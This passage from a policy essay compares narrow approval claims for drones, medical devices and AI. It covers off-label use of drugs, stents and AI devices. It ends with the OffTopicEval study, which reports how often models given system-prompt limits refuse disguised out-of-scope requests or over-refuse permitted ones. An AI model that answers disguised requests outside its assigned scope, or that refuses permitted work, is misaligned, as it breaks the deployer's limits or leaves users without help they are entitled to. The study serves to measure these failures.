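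With the same classifier, narrowing sometimes saves tests even on a pooled claim. Suppose a customer wants proof that accuracy exceeds 90 per cent. If true accuracy is 90.7 per cent, the maker needs about 11,000 pictures for an 80 per cent chance of proving this at 95 per cent confidence. If the maker drops dogs from the claim, accuracy rises to 95 per cent and about 180 pictures are enough. Narrowing a pooled claim saves no tests when the excluded conditions are about as hard as the rest. A maker saves most by excluding the conditions its product handles worst, so a buyer would benefit from asking which those are.

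### The same drone over a field and over a town

European drone regulators have set out the relationship between conditions and evidence in tables. Their method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), covers flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need full aircraft certification from the outset. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the current version in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

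The safety target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, wherever the drone flies. How often the operator may lose control of the drone depends on where it flies. A crash in an empty field probably kills nobody, so a drone that flies only there can crash more often and still meet the target.

Take a drone 3 metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second. Its operator starts with a table that sets the drone's size and speed against the number of people below, which gives a ground risk class. A second table combines this with an air risk class, from a to d, for the likelihood of meeting a crewed aircraft. The result is a "specific assurance and integrity level" (SAIL) from I to VI. If the air risk class is b in both places, the requirements compare as follows:

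| | Controlled area, with no outsiders present | Town with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class, before any safeguards | 1 | 6 |
| SAIL | II | V |
| Proof for the 17 safety objectives | None for 6, low for 10, medium for 1 | Medium for 2, high for 15 |
| Evidence about the drone's design | The authority may accept the designer's own statement | A type certificate from EASA |

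Airspace over a town may well be busier, but the operation would still be SAIL V in air risk class c. At the low level of proof, the operator declares that it meets an objective, and the authority may ask to see the evidence. At the high level, the authority or a body it designates has to verify the claim. So the same aircraft can need a few declarations in one place and the approval process for crewed aircraft in another.

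The savings come in steps, because a narrower claim doesn't always lower the SAIL. Over remote land with fewer than five people per square kilometre, the drone's ground risk class is 3 and its SAIL is II. If the operator fences off that land to keep everyone out, the claim is narrower but the SAIL is still II. The SAIL is III over farmland with up to 50 people per square kilometre, and IV over scattered housing with up to 500.

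Better equipment can take the place of a narrower claim. A parachute that greatly reduces the harm from a crash can lower the ground risk class by two, which would bring the flight over the town down to SAIL III. EASA would have to verify the parachute, but the authority could accept the designer's statement for much of the rest.

An operator flying over the controlled area also has to show that the drone will stay there. The assessment covers the surroundings out to 6.3 km, the distance this drone flies in three minutes at full speed. If the surroundings average between 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre and buildings there would give little protection, a SAIL II flight needs a medium level of proof for containment. A SAIL V flight needs only a low level, because its operator has already given stronger evidence that the drone will remain under control. If the surroundings are as densely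 populated as a city centre, the SAIL II flight needs a high level, and EASA has to verify the containment system.

A use limit on a language model serves the same purpose as containment. The SORA tables suggest that a maker who has proved less about its product should have to prove more about the limit.

EASA also tells operators not to add areas they don't intend to use just to change which people count as neighbours. AI regulators could expect similar attempts to draw a favourable boundary, and would find them harder to detect. A drone's width and a town's population are easy to check, but there is no agreed scale for how much more dangerous a question about chest pain is than one about a rash. FDA's grid of autonomy and harm is a first attempt at such a scale for medicine.

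### IDx-DR, a narrow claim that worked

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the FDA in any field of medicine. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It reports whether it has detected more than a mild form of the disease, or that the photographs are too poor to judge.

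FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits the claim for IDx-DR to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400. It also warns patients not to rely on the software to detect any other disease.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this claim at ten American primary care clinics. The maker, IDx, funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept IDx away from the results until the end. The plan called for 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. The researchers enrolled 900 people and could fully analyse the results of 819.

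IDx-DR detected 87.2 per cent of the people who had the disease, against a goal of 85 per cent, and cleared 90.7 per cent of those who didn't, against a goal of 82.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true rate could be below the goal. The statistical plan only required the trial to rule out a detection rate of 75 per cent or less.

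FDA's modest standard did much to keep the trial small. A product that misses one patient in eight still detects a larger share of cases than ophthalmologists did in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, where direct examination of the eye found between 33 and 73 per cent. To show that its product missed fewer than 1 case in 1,000, IDx would have had to test 2,995 people with the disease without missing one. At the trial's rate of disease, that would have taken more than 12,000 participants.

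FDA also accepted pooled results. The researchers found no significant difference in the detection rate by race, sex or clinic, but they analysed only 12 Asian participants, too few to reveal much. A separate claim for a rarer form of the disease would have been expensive. Only 19 participants had swelling at the centre of the retina visible on a detailed scan, and IDx-DR flagged 16 of them (84 per cent, with a confidence interval of 60 to 97 per cent). To find 149 such patients at the same rate, the researchers would have needed about 6,400 participants.

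Limiting the claim to one camera may have saved less. IDx could have photographed the same people with several cameras, which would have meant longer visits but not more patients. However narrow the claim, IDx would still have had to pay for certified photographers near each clinic, expert readers to establish who had the disease, and contractors to manage the data and protect it from interference.

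IDx saved money by reusing this evidence for a later version of its product. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes how that version reached the market using images from the original trial. The new version detected 87.7 per cent of cases, compared with 87.4 per cent for the old one. The maker has since renamed the product LumineticsCore, but Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* still lists only the Topcon NW400 camera, so the claim doesn't cover clinics that use other cameras.

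The result also depends on what counts as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a separate test on images from patients in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System. IDx-DR detected 91 per cent of cases under one grading scheme and 68 per cent under another. A buyer who knows the camera and the patient group but not the grading scheme could easily misread the claim.

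### What FDA charges

IDx-DR was a new kind of device, so it took the "De Novo" route, for products of low to moderate risk that have no equivalent on the market. Its later version could use the cheaper 510(k) route because the first one was already on sale. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* gives these fees for applications from October 2026 to September 2027:

| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
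|---|---|---|
| 510(k), for a device equivalent to one on the market | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices | $636,732 | $159,183 |

A maker that shapes its claim to match an existing product can therefore save about $162,000 in fees. Most makers take this cheaper 510(k) route. According to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, the agency received 4,151 510(k) applications and 69 De Novo requests in the 2025 financial year. The larger saving usually comes from having to produce less evidence, since a company that uses the 510(k) route may be able to avoid a clinical trial, as UpDoc did. A device cleared at this lower cost may still come into wide use, which is a problem the next section discusses.

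The fee for a 510(k) application doesn't depend on how much the maker claims. An application for five uses costs the same as an application for one, if FDA will accept the five together. Ten separate 510(k) applications would cost $286,530, more than one De Novo request, and 23 would cost more than a premarket approval. Most companies also pay $13,785 a year to register each establishment, however narrow their products' claims.

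### The cost of knowing the conditions

A maker can't test a narrower set of conditions until it has defined them. Engineers can easily set limits on many individual conditions, such as a maximum speed or a minimum height, but it is harder to say which combinations belong inside the ODD. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider some of these relationships between conditions almost impossible to define in advance (*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). If engineers list only the limits, the ODD may include combinations that nobody has tested, such as the highest speed in the worst visibility.

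Experts normally write the ODD early in development. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose deriving it later from recorded data. Each record of conditions that belong inside the ODD becomes an anchor point. A formula then gives any new set of conditions, $x$, a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each anchor, and combines the scores:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

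If there are two anchors and the new conditions score 0.6 on one and 0.5 on the other, the combined score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The conditions count as inside the ODD if the combined score reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold using held-back records and decide how often it may wrongly exclude suitable conditions. They also supply records of conditions known to be outside the ODD. If one of those scores too highly, the method shrinks the reach of the anchor that contributes most to the score, and repeats this until the score is low enough.

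This automates drawing the boundary, but people still have to collect the records, decide which ones belong inside, resolve conflicts and document their choices. Rare conditions can make the collection very slow. If a combination occurs on 1 flight in 10,000, engineers need data from about 30,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They also need further tests to prove that the AI works in the recorded conditions, even if the boundary around those conditions is good.

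The cost of defining and detecting the boundary doesn't shrink in proportion to the claim. The maker of a car approved only for dry roads needs a precise definition of "dry" and a sensor that can detect the difference, which the maker of a car approved for all weather doesn't need. Christensen and colleagues also describe every condition by a list of numbers, which is difficult to do for language models. Engineers can record an aircraft's speed and height as numbers, but there is no obvious way to do the same for "an ordinary question about a lease".

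### When one broad claim becomes cheaper

A maker with several markets can seek one broad approval or a series of narrow ones. Let $F_b$ be the fixed cost of the broad approval, including its hazard analysis, ODD and application, and $N$ the number of combinations it covers. Each narrow approval has a fixed cost $F_n$ and covers $n$ combinations. It also needs a use limit, which costs $L$. If the evidence for each combination costs $c$, then $k$ narrow approvals cost less than the broad one when:

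$$k < \frac{F_b + cN}{F_n + L + cn}$$

Return to the image software with 60 combinations, and suppose that each test costs $20. The evidence for one combination then costs about $60,000. Let the fixed costs be $1 million for a broad approval and $600,000 for a narrow one that covers six combinations, and let the use limit cost $200,000. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

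| | One broad approval | One narrow approval | Most narrow approvals that still cost less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proof in every combination | $4.6 million | $1.16 million | 3 |
| Separate proof, but later approvals reuse $500,000 of fixed work | $4.6 million | $1.16 million, then $660,000 each | 6 |
| Pooled proof, with 2,995 tests for each approval | $1.06 million | $860,000 | 1 |

The narrow claim covers six of the 60 combinations for a quarter of the broad claim's cost, which is a good deal for a company that needs only those six. Covering all 60 would take ten narrow approvals and cost $11.6 million, or $7.1 million if the company could reuse its fixed work. With pooled proof, just two narrow approvals cost more than the broad claim.

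A competency assessment of a medical chatbot would therefore save the most if the regulator accepted results pooled across medical complaints. If the regulator required separate proof for each complaint, a broad approval would save some fixed costs but would not reduce the testing.

A general-purpose model has an open-ended list of uses, so no one can give a value for $N$. The first few narrow approvals may still be affordable. But if hundreds of companies build products on one model, each will compare only its own costs, and none will see that their combined costs exceed the cost of a shared assessment.

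### A claim too narrow to use

A maker can keep narrowing a claim to make it cheaper to prove, until the claim no longer covers what buyers do with the product. In 1995, US government evaluators gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a "C2" security rating, which helped suppliers sell computers to government. They evaluated it without a network connection. Most offices wanted to connect their computers to one another, and the rating didn't cover that use.

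Windows 2000 later passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, at a level called EAL4. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the level describes how thoroughly evaluators check a product against its security requirements, not how demanding those requirements are. The requirements for Windows 2000 assumed that users would be well managed and not hostile, and that any attacks would be accidental or casual. Shapiro therefore thought the result gave buyers little reason to trust a computer connected to the internet, where attackers are hostile and determined.

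IDx-DR's claim was also narrow, but a clinic could stay within it by buying the right camera, whereas few offices could have done their work on computers with no network.

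## How drugs and medical devices come to be used beyond their approval

US doctors may legally use IDx-DR on patients outside its approved claim, just as they may prescribe a drug approved only for epilepsy to treat migraine. This practice, called off-label use, is the best-documented case of products being used beyond their approved limits. Researchers have counted off-label prescriptions and compared their side effects with those of approved use, and court records show how some manufacturers profited.

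### Whom the law restrains

A company needs FDA approval or clearance for each intended use of a medical product before marketing it for that use, as *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024) explains. Use for another disease or in another group of patients is off-label, and most definitions also include use at another dose. The company may not promote these uses. However, a doctor may prescribe an approved drug to any patient for any purpose, according to *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*.

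Congress wanted FDA to regulate trade in medical products and leave the practice of medicine alone. *Off-Label Medical Device Use* (2003), an article in Endovascular Today by FDA reviewer Dorothy Abel, quotes the provision for devices, under which nothing in the statute limits a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition. The Supreme Court has called off-label use "an accepted and necessary corollary" of this arrangement.

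According to Abel, a doctor who uses a product off-label has to know it well, rely on sound evidence and keep records, and she or her hospital takes on the liability. Abel adds that a maker that learns of off-label use must either seek approval for it or discourage it. In Abel's view, occasional off-label use is a matter for the doctor, but once it becomes routine, the FDA and the maker have to deal with it.

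So the approval limits what the company may say, and a trained professional decides what happens to the patient.

### How common it is

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley et al., 2006) examined 160 commonly prescribed drugs using a nationally representative survey of American doctors from 2001. It classified each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. About 150 million uses, or 21 per cent of the total, were off-label, and 73 per cent of those had little or no support. About 15 per cent of all use therefore had neither FDA approval nor strong scientific support.

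The share varied widely between drugs. It was 46 per cent for anticonvulsants as a class and 83 per cent for one of them, gabapentin.

A Canadian team led by Tewodros Eguale found a lower rate. Of 151,305 prescriptions from primary care clinics in Quebec, 11.8 per cent were off-label, and 80.9 per cent of those lacked strong evidence, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. The team had unusually good data because the doctors recorded why they prescribed each drug. Most health records don't include the reason, so researchers have to guess it from the patient's diagnoses.

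Estimates of off-label use depend heavily on how researchers match prescriptions to conditions. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million American prescriptions reported by households from 2016 to 2021. When they counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which FDA had approved the drug, 25 per cent were off-label. When they considered only the condition linked to that prescription, the figure rose to 44 per cent. For example, if a patient with both epilepsy and migraine is prescribed gabapentin for the migraine, the looser test counts the prescription as on-label because the drug is approved for epilepsy.

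Both tests compare drugs with diseases and ignore age, so they miss off-label use when a child takes a drug that the FDA approved for the child's disease only in adults. This probably explains why the off-label rate for children in this study is about the same as for everyone else, while other researchers find far higher rates in children.

Blankart and Lichtenberg also cite an estimate by Bradford and colleagues that the US rate rose from 30 per cent in 1993 to 38 per cent in 2008. The methods of all these studies differ too much to compare them for a trend, so I would trust only the rough range of a tenth to two-fifths of prescriptions.

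Off-label use can also start quickly. Research cited in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* found that within six months of a new drug's approval, off-label use made up as much as 43 per cent of its prescriptions. A regulator that waits a few years to check whether a limit on a drug's use has held may find that another use is already well established among doctors.

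### Whether patients come to harm

Eguale's team followed 46,021 patients and recorded 3,484 adverse drug events, meaning injuries or side effects from a drug. There were 19.7 events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use and 12.5 per 10,000 of on-label use. For 1,000 patients who each take one drug for a year, that is about 24 events off-label and 15 on-label. The off-label rate was 58 per cent higher, or 44 per cent higher after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients.

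The excess risk came from the uses that lacked strong evidence. McGill University's *BEWARE*, a press release about the study, says that off-label use with strong evidence carried about the same risk as approved use. The study was observational, so some of the excess may reflect doctors turning to poorly supported treatments for patients who were already doing badly. But if the finding is right, the added risk comes from using treatments without strong evidence rather than from off-label use itself, and the label is only a rough guide to where that evidence is missing.

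Smaller studies don't all find more adverse reactions to off-label prescriptions. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 230 patients, with an average age of 10, at an Italian children's hospital. Their doctors detected adverse reactions to 13.0 per cent of off-label prescriptions and 13.4 per cent of on-label ones. But children who took two or three off-label drugs at once had much higher odds of a reaction. Those estimates are very imprecise, and a child on three such drugs is likely to be seriously ill.

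Blankart and Lichtenberg link off-label use to worse health and higher medical spending, after controlling for 477 medical conditions, but their data can't show which came first. They also found that 56 per cent of on-label prescriptions went to someone with a contraindication, a condition that makes a drug too risky for that patient, compared with 49 per cent of off-label ones. Only a third of all prescriptions were both for an approved use and free of contraindications. A count of off-label use therefore misses cases where doctors keep to a product's stated purpose but ignore the conditions attached to it.

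### Children and cancer patients

A ban on off-label prescribing would especially hurt children. Drug companies have often left children out of trials, partly because of concerns about their safety, so many drugs are not approved for them. A doctor treating a sick child may have to choose between an off-label drug and no drug. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites a large study in which 62 per cent of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription. For children in hospital, *Analysis of off-label drug use and its influencing factors in pediatric patients* gives a worldwide estimate of 46 per cent, with figures of 38 per cent for North America and 54 per cent for Australia.

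Estimates of off-label use in cancer treatment range from 41 to 75 per cent. The FDA may approve a cancer drug for one type of tumour at one stage, and the same drug may well work on a related tumour. A rare cancer may have too few patients for a trial, and patients who have run out of approved treatments can't wait for one.

The record in cancer isn't uniformly good, however. Blankart and Lichtenberg describe a Swiss study in which 57 per cent of requests to insurers for cancer treatments were off-label. Although each request was reviewed, insurers were no more likely to pay when clinical trials supported the treatment.

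Off-label use can also produce new knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin to prevent heart attacks before the FDA approved it for that use. A company has little reason to pay for trials of an old drug that any competitor can sell, so its label may stay out of date for years after the evidence changes.

### Stents for the bile duct that went into arteries

Manufacturers can exploit doctors' freedom to use products beyond their approval. A company can get approval for the use that is cheapest to prove safe and effective, then earn most of its money from another use.

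A stent is a small tube that holds open a passage in the body. Biliary stents are meant for bile ducts blocked by cancer. The FDA cleared only a couple of them in 1994, but makers brought out almost 30 new ones in 2001. Abel thought it more likely that doctors were putting the stents into blood vessels than that bile-duct cancer had become that much more common.

The maker chooses which use to seek approval for, and the bile duct was a much easier choice than an artery. Bile duct patients had about six months to live, so FDA had little reason to worry about long-term risks, and it cleared the stents by the cheaper 510(k) route without clinical data. A stent for an artery needed a clinical trial and tests of how it withstands a pulse. The pulse tests mattered because, at 70 beats a minute, an artery flexes the stent about 37 million times a year, and many artery patients could expect to live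 for years.

FDA wrote to the makers to remind them that they must label the stents for their actual use, and began to state in each clearance that the device was not approved for blood vessels. It took further action from 2006 to 2008. In the years up to 2006, about 90 per cent of the problem reports it received about these stents involved off-label use. A decade later, the share was below 40 per cent.

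The lower share may reflect real progress, but reports of this kind don't show how many stents doctors used or how many failed. It could also have fallen because makers had by then brought out stents approved for arteries. Reports of off-label use still included deaths and serious injuries.

Prosecutions of stent makers had mixed results. A former salesman accused Guidant, whose stent business Abbott bought in 2006, of marketing biliary stents for blood vessels between 2004 and 2006. The case could have cost Abbott as much as $1 billion. Medtech Insight's *Abbott Wins Off-Label Stent Marketing Suit* reports Abbott's argument that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, knew biliary stents were the standard of care in arteries. The jury sided with Abbott. Abbott paid $5.475 million in another case, in which the Justice Department accused it of paying doctors to get its stents into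 hospitals, a different offence from off-label marketing.

In a similar case, NS Medical Devices reports that the manufacturer Atrium reached a settlement over its iCast airway stent. A former saleswoman said the company had used a system of referral dinners to persuade doctors to put the stent into elderly patients' arteries.

The Abbott verdict illustrates how a limit on use can gradually lose its effect. Once enough doctors ignore the limit, insurers pay for the excluded use and hospitals plan around that use. A jury may then find it hard to see what the company did wrong.

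### Screws for the legs that went into spines

In the 1980s, AcroMed wanted to sell plates and screws that surgeons could fix to the pedicles, the short bridges of bone at the back of each vertebra. The FDA refused, saying that the system was not equivalent to others on the market and posed new risks, including "screw failure", according to Orthopedics This Week. AcroMed would have needed the more demanding form of approval.

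With help from Buckman, a consultancy, AcroMed then split the system into its parts and applied for clearance of the plates and screws separately. It no longer mentioned the spine and gave the intended use as surgery on the long bones of the arms and legs. FDA cleared both parts in February 1986, as the LSU Law Center recounts, but surgeons put them into spines.

Thousands of patients later said the screws had injured them. Lee's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a federal judge's ruling in one of the cases, counts more than 5,000 plaintiffs and more than 2,000 lawsuits against makers of such devices. AcroMed agreed to pay $100 million to settle the claims against it.

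The patients also sued Buckman for deceiving FDA about what the screws were for. At the Supreme Court, Buckman's lawyer argued that the statement of intended use is "not a factual representation" of how people will use the device on the market (The Gray Sheet's *Supreme Court Questions Whether 510(k) "Intended Use" Must Be Bona Fide*). On that reading, the statement only names the use the maker wants FDA to assess. Buckman won, but on other grounds. In *Buckman Company v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the court held that federal law leaves it to FDA to punish fraud against FDA, so patients can't sue over it under state law. The justices worried that such suits would impede competition and delay the prescription of appropriate off-label uses.

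By then the spinal use had become accepted. FDA's *Orthopedic Devices* (1995) proposed to put certain pedicle screw systems in a lower risk class, and spine surgeons compiled the records of past patients as evidence. FDA made the change in 1998. Surgeons who had used the screws beyond their clearance could say they had been right. The patients whose records supplied that evidence had not agreed to join a trial, and many may not have known that FDA had turned down the spinal use.

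### Gabapentin

The FDA approved gabapentin (Neurontin) in 1993 for people with epilepsy to take alongside other drugs that didn't fully control their seizures. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, promoted it for bipolar disorder, migraine and several kinds of pain. Sales rose from less than $100 million in 1995 to about $2.7 billion in 2003. Epilepsy patients alone could not plausibly account for that growth, and Radley's figure of 83 per cent off-label use dates from the middle of this period.

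The sales force promoted gabapentin for unapproved uses, some of which turned out to be sound. In 2002, FDA approved the drug for the nerve pain that can follow shingles. Other promoted uses had already failed by then. In a trial for bipolar disorder, patients who took a placebo did at least as well as those who took gabapentin.

In 2004, Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million, about 16 per cent of one year's sales.

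Gabapentin differs from the stents and screws because Warner-Lambert had done proper trials for its first claim, and nothing suggests that it chose epilepsy as a pretext. The drug turned out to have a much bigger market than its approved use did. So a regulator can't prevent this kind of off-label use by catching insincere applications.

### Fines, free speech and FDA's new guidance

Since the law leaves doctors free to prescribe products for unapproved uses, US authorities have concentrated on what companies say about them. In 2009, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, equal to about 17 days of its revenue, mostly over the painkiller Bextra, which it had promoted for uses and doses that FDA had refused to approve on safety grounds. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion. It had promoted the antidepressants Paxil for children and Wellbutrin for weight loss and sexual problems, and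 had withheld safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia. The payment was about 11 per cent of the three drugs' sales over the years the settlement covered, which were about $28 billion.

These comparisons overstate how well the companies did. Much of the $28 billion came from approved uses, and sales aren't profit. On the other hand, companies also have to weigh the chance of getting caught. Let $G$ be the profit from unlawful promotion, $P$ the penalty and $q$ the probability of having to pay it. Promotion loses money on average only if

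$$qP > G$$

If prosecutors catch one company in three, the penalty has to exceed three times the profit to deter them. Many of these cases began only because an employee came forward. I doubt the fines for the biggest drugs were large enough, although nobody outside the companies can calculate the profit precisely.

The courts have since made such prosecutions harder. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, had told doctors that Xyrem, a drug for narcolepsy, could help with other conditions such as fibromyalgia. A jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the verdict by two votes to one. The majority held that the government had violated his right to free speech by prosecuting him for promoting a use that doctors could lawfully prescribe. The ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut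 and Vermont, and it doesn't protect false or misleading claims. But it weakened the restriction on promotion, which was the only part of the system that made the label binding on anyone.

In its January 2025 guidance, FDA partly accepts this and describes how a company may send doctors scientific information about an unapproved use without FDA treating this as evidence that the company intends to sell the product for that use. The information must be truthful, come from scientifically sound studies and disclose that FDA hasn't approved the use. The company should keep it separate from its advertising and may not send it to patients on these terms. Doctors may be better informed as a result, since previously they often got only hints from salesmen. However, the company still chooses which studies to send, and it has no reason to choose discouraging ones.

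Changes to labels and insurance rules have a mixed record. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a study in which they failed to reduce unsupported prescribing of drugs that raise red blood cell counts. The FDA's campaign on biliary stents seems to have worked better, perhaps because it targeted only a few manufacturers.

### AI devices outside their label

In April 2022, FDA warned hospitals about software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans of people who may have had a stroke. FDA had cleared the software only to move suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue, and the radiologist is still supposed to read every scan. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (FDA, 2022) says that information from real-world use suggested some providers might not know this. A doctor who assumes an unflagged scan is clear may miss a stroke. Some of these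 programs don't examine all the large vessels of the brain.

A doctor who prescribes gabapentin for migraine has decided to do so, but a hospital can gradually start using the stroke software off-label without anyone deciding to. The software is quick and usually right, the night shift is busy, and the staff come to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

Use in children is the other known problem. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that tested AI models designed for adults on children's scans without adapting them. Performance fell in all but two. The models had found 68 to 100 per cent of lung nodules in adults but found only 26 to 68 per cent in children, and performance was worst in children aged two or under across all kinds of task. Many of the studies used small or unrepresentative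 groups of patients, and several used the same patients, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Models can also wrongly flag harmless findings. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026) mentions an adult algorithm for thyroid nodules that correctly cleared fewer than 40 per cent of the harmless ones in children.

Doctors who treat children have few alternatives to using AI devices off-label. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 952 AI devices on FDA's list in November 2024. Only 42 had labels that specifically included patients under 18, and five were exclusively for children. Seven companies had gone back to FDA to add children to the label of a device that was for adults or had no stated age.

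About 60 per cent of the labels didn't mention age. If a doctor uses one of those devices on a four-year-old, the use may not technically be off-label, even if the maker tested the device only on adults. *How AI should be used in radiology* found that a significant number of commercial radiology products had incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use. No one, including FDA, can measure how often users exceed a limit that the maker never properly stated. I know of no study that has tried to count off-label use of AI devices as Radley and colleagues did for drugs.

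Whitney et al. argue that a complete ban on off-label use of imaging AI would deprive patients of some benefits. They want developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients to share responsibility for setting the limits of such use. This is sensible but limited, because the stent makers, surgeons and insurers also shared responsibility, and each could blame the others.

### From prescriptions to prompts

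The main difference between off-label prescribing and a consumer's use of a general-purpose chatbot is the doctor. The law tolerates off-label prescribing because someone with medical training considers the patient, keeps a record and can lose her licence. A man who asks a chatbot whether to double his blood-pressure tablets has no such person involved. If doctors write most of their off-label prescriptions without good evidence despite these incentives, consumers are unlikely to do better.

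A chatbot can also suggest an unapproved use itself, whereas a company had to send a salesman to suggest that a pill might help with migraine. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* is about generative AI that recommends medical products for unapproved purposes, which FDA forbids the products' makers to do. A chatbot can likewise recommend itself for uses outside its own limits. If a user of the lease summariser asks whether it can help with her divorce and it says yes, it has promoted an unapproved use without any executive approving the message.

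Providers have one great advantage over drug makers because they can see what people do with the product. A drug maker ships tablets to wholesalers and learns from surveys, if at all, what doctors prescribe them for. Eguale's team could count off-label use only because the Quebec clinics recorded a reason for each prescription. A company that runs a language model on its own servers receives every request. It could sample 1,000 of the lease summariser's requests at random each week, and if 8 per cent of requests were about divorce, the sample would contain about 80 of them. The company could therefore detect unintended use earlier than anyone could have with the stents.

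The provider can also block those requests when it finds them, or close the account, whereas a drug maker can't stop a tablet from working on a disease it wasn't approved for. The next section covers how well such blocks work.

A provider cannot see everything its model is used for. It receives nothing from customers who run the model on their own computers, and contracts with some business customers limit its ability to keep or read their requests. Even when it can read a request, the text may not reveal the purpose. "What is the maximum dose of methotrexate?" might come from a pharmacist, a novelist or a frightened patient.

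Under the duty that Abel describes, a maker that knows of regular off-label use has to get it approved or discourage it. This would be much more demanding for an AI provider with complete logs, which would find it harder to plead ignorance. At present, the law mostly relies on the maker's stated intent. Under EU device law, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose in individual patients. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers this intent difficult, if not impossible, to prove for a general model such as ChatGPT, whose provider disclaims medical use. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI would narrow this loophole for uses that the provider hasn't consistently excluded.

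A regulator that prevented all unapproved uses would also lose their benefits. In medicine, the person who loses out might be a sick child who needs a drug approved only for adults. The AI equivalent is a person whose need no maker thought it worth paying to prove its system could meet, such as a farmer with a legal question in a language with few speakers. Unlike a doctor, who can make an exception for one patient, a filter applies the same rule to everyone it covers.

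Logs might help a provider see which new uses are popular enough to justify an application, but they wouldn't show whether those uses are safe. Eguale's team knew both why each patient took a drug and what happened to her afterwards, whereas a chatbot provider sees only the man's question about his tablets and the chatbot's reply, and usually never finds out whether he took them.

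## Whether a general model can be held to one use

The maker of a diabetes app built on a general-purpose model can still try to stop the model from answering questions about rashes, divorce or tax. The cheapest way is to instruct the model to answer only questions about diabetes. The maker can also put a filter between the model and the patient, check who is using the app, or forbid other uses in a contract that the law may back up.

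### Telling the model its job

A company that builds a product on a language model normally writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives with every request. For the diabetes app, the instructions might be to record glucose readings, symptoms and doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, and to decline all other requests. Someone can write this in an afternoon, and the company then pays only to process a little extra text.

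In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it could do, what it had to refuse and how to resist manipulation, with examples of good replies. They tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in these roles. Each assistant got 50 questions within its domain, 3,351 factual exam questions on other subjects, and a disguised version of each of those exam questions.

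A model can do badly by answering too much or by refusing too much, so the score combines both. Let $A$ be the percentage of permitted requests that the model accepts, and $R$ the percentage of out-of-domain requests that it refuses, averaged over the plain and disguised versions. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

Qwen-3 235B, for example, accepted 99.05 per cent of the permitted requests ($A$). It refused 99.32 per cent of the plain out-of-domain requests but only 28.70 per cent of the disguised ones, which average to an $R$ of 64.01 per cent. The score is the harmonic mean of $A$ and $R$, which is 77.77, while their ordinary average is 81.53. The harmonic mean is closer to the weaker figure, and a model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero.

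These are the English results for three open-weight models and three that their developers keep on their own servers:

| Model | Permitted requests accepted | Plain out-of-domain requests refused | Disguised ones refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
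| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |

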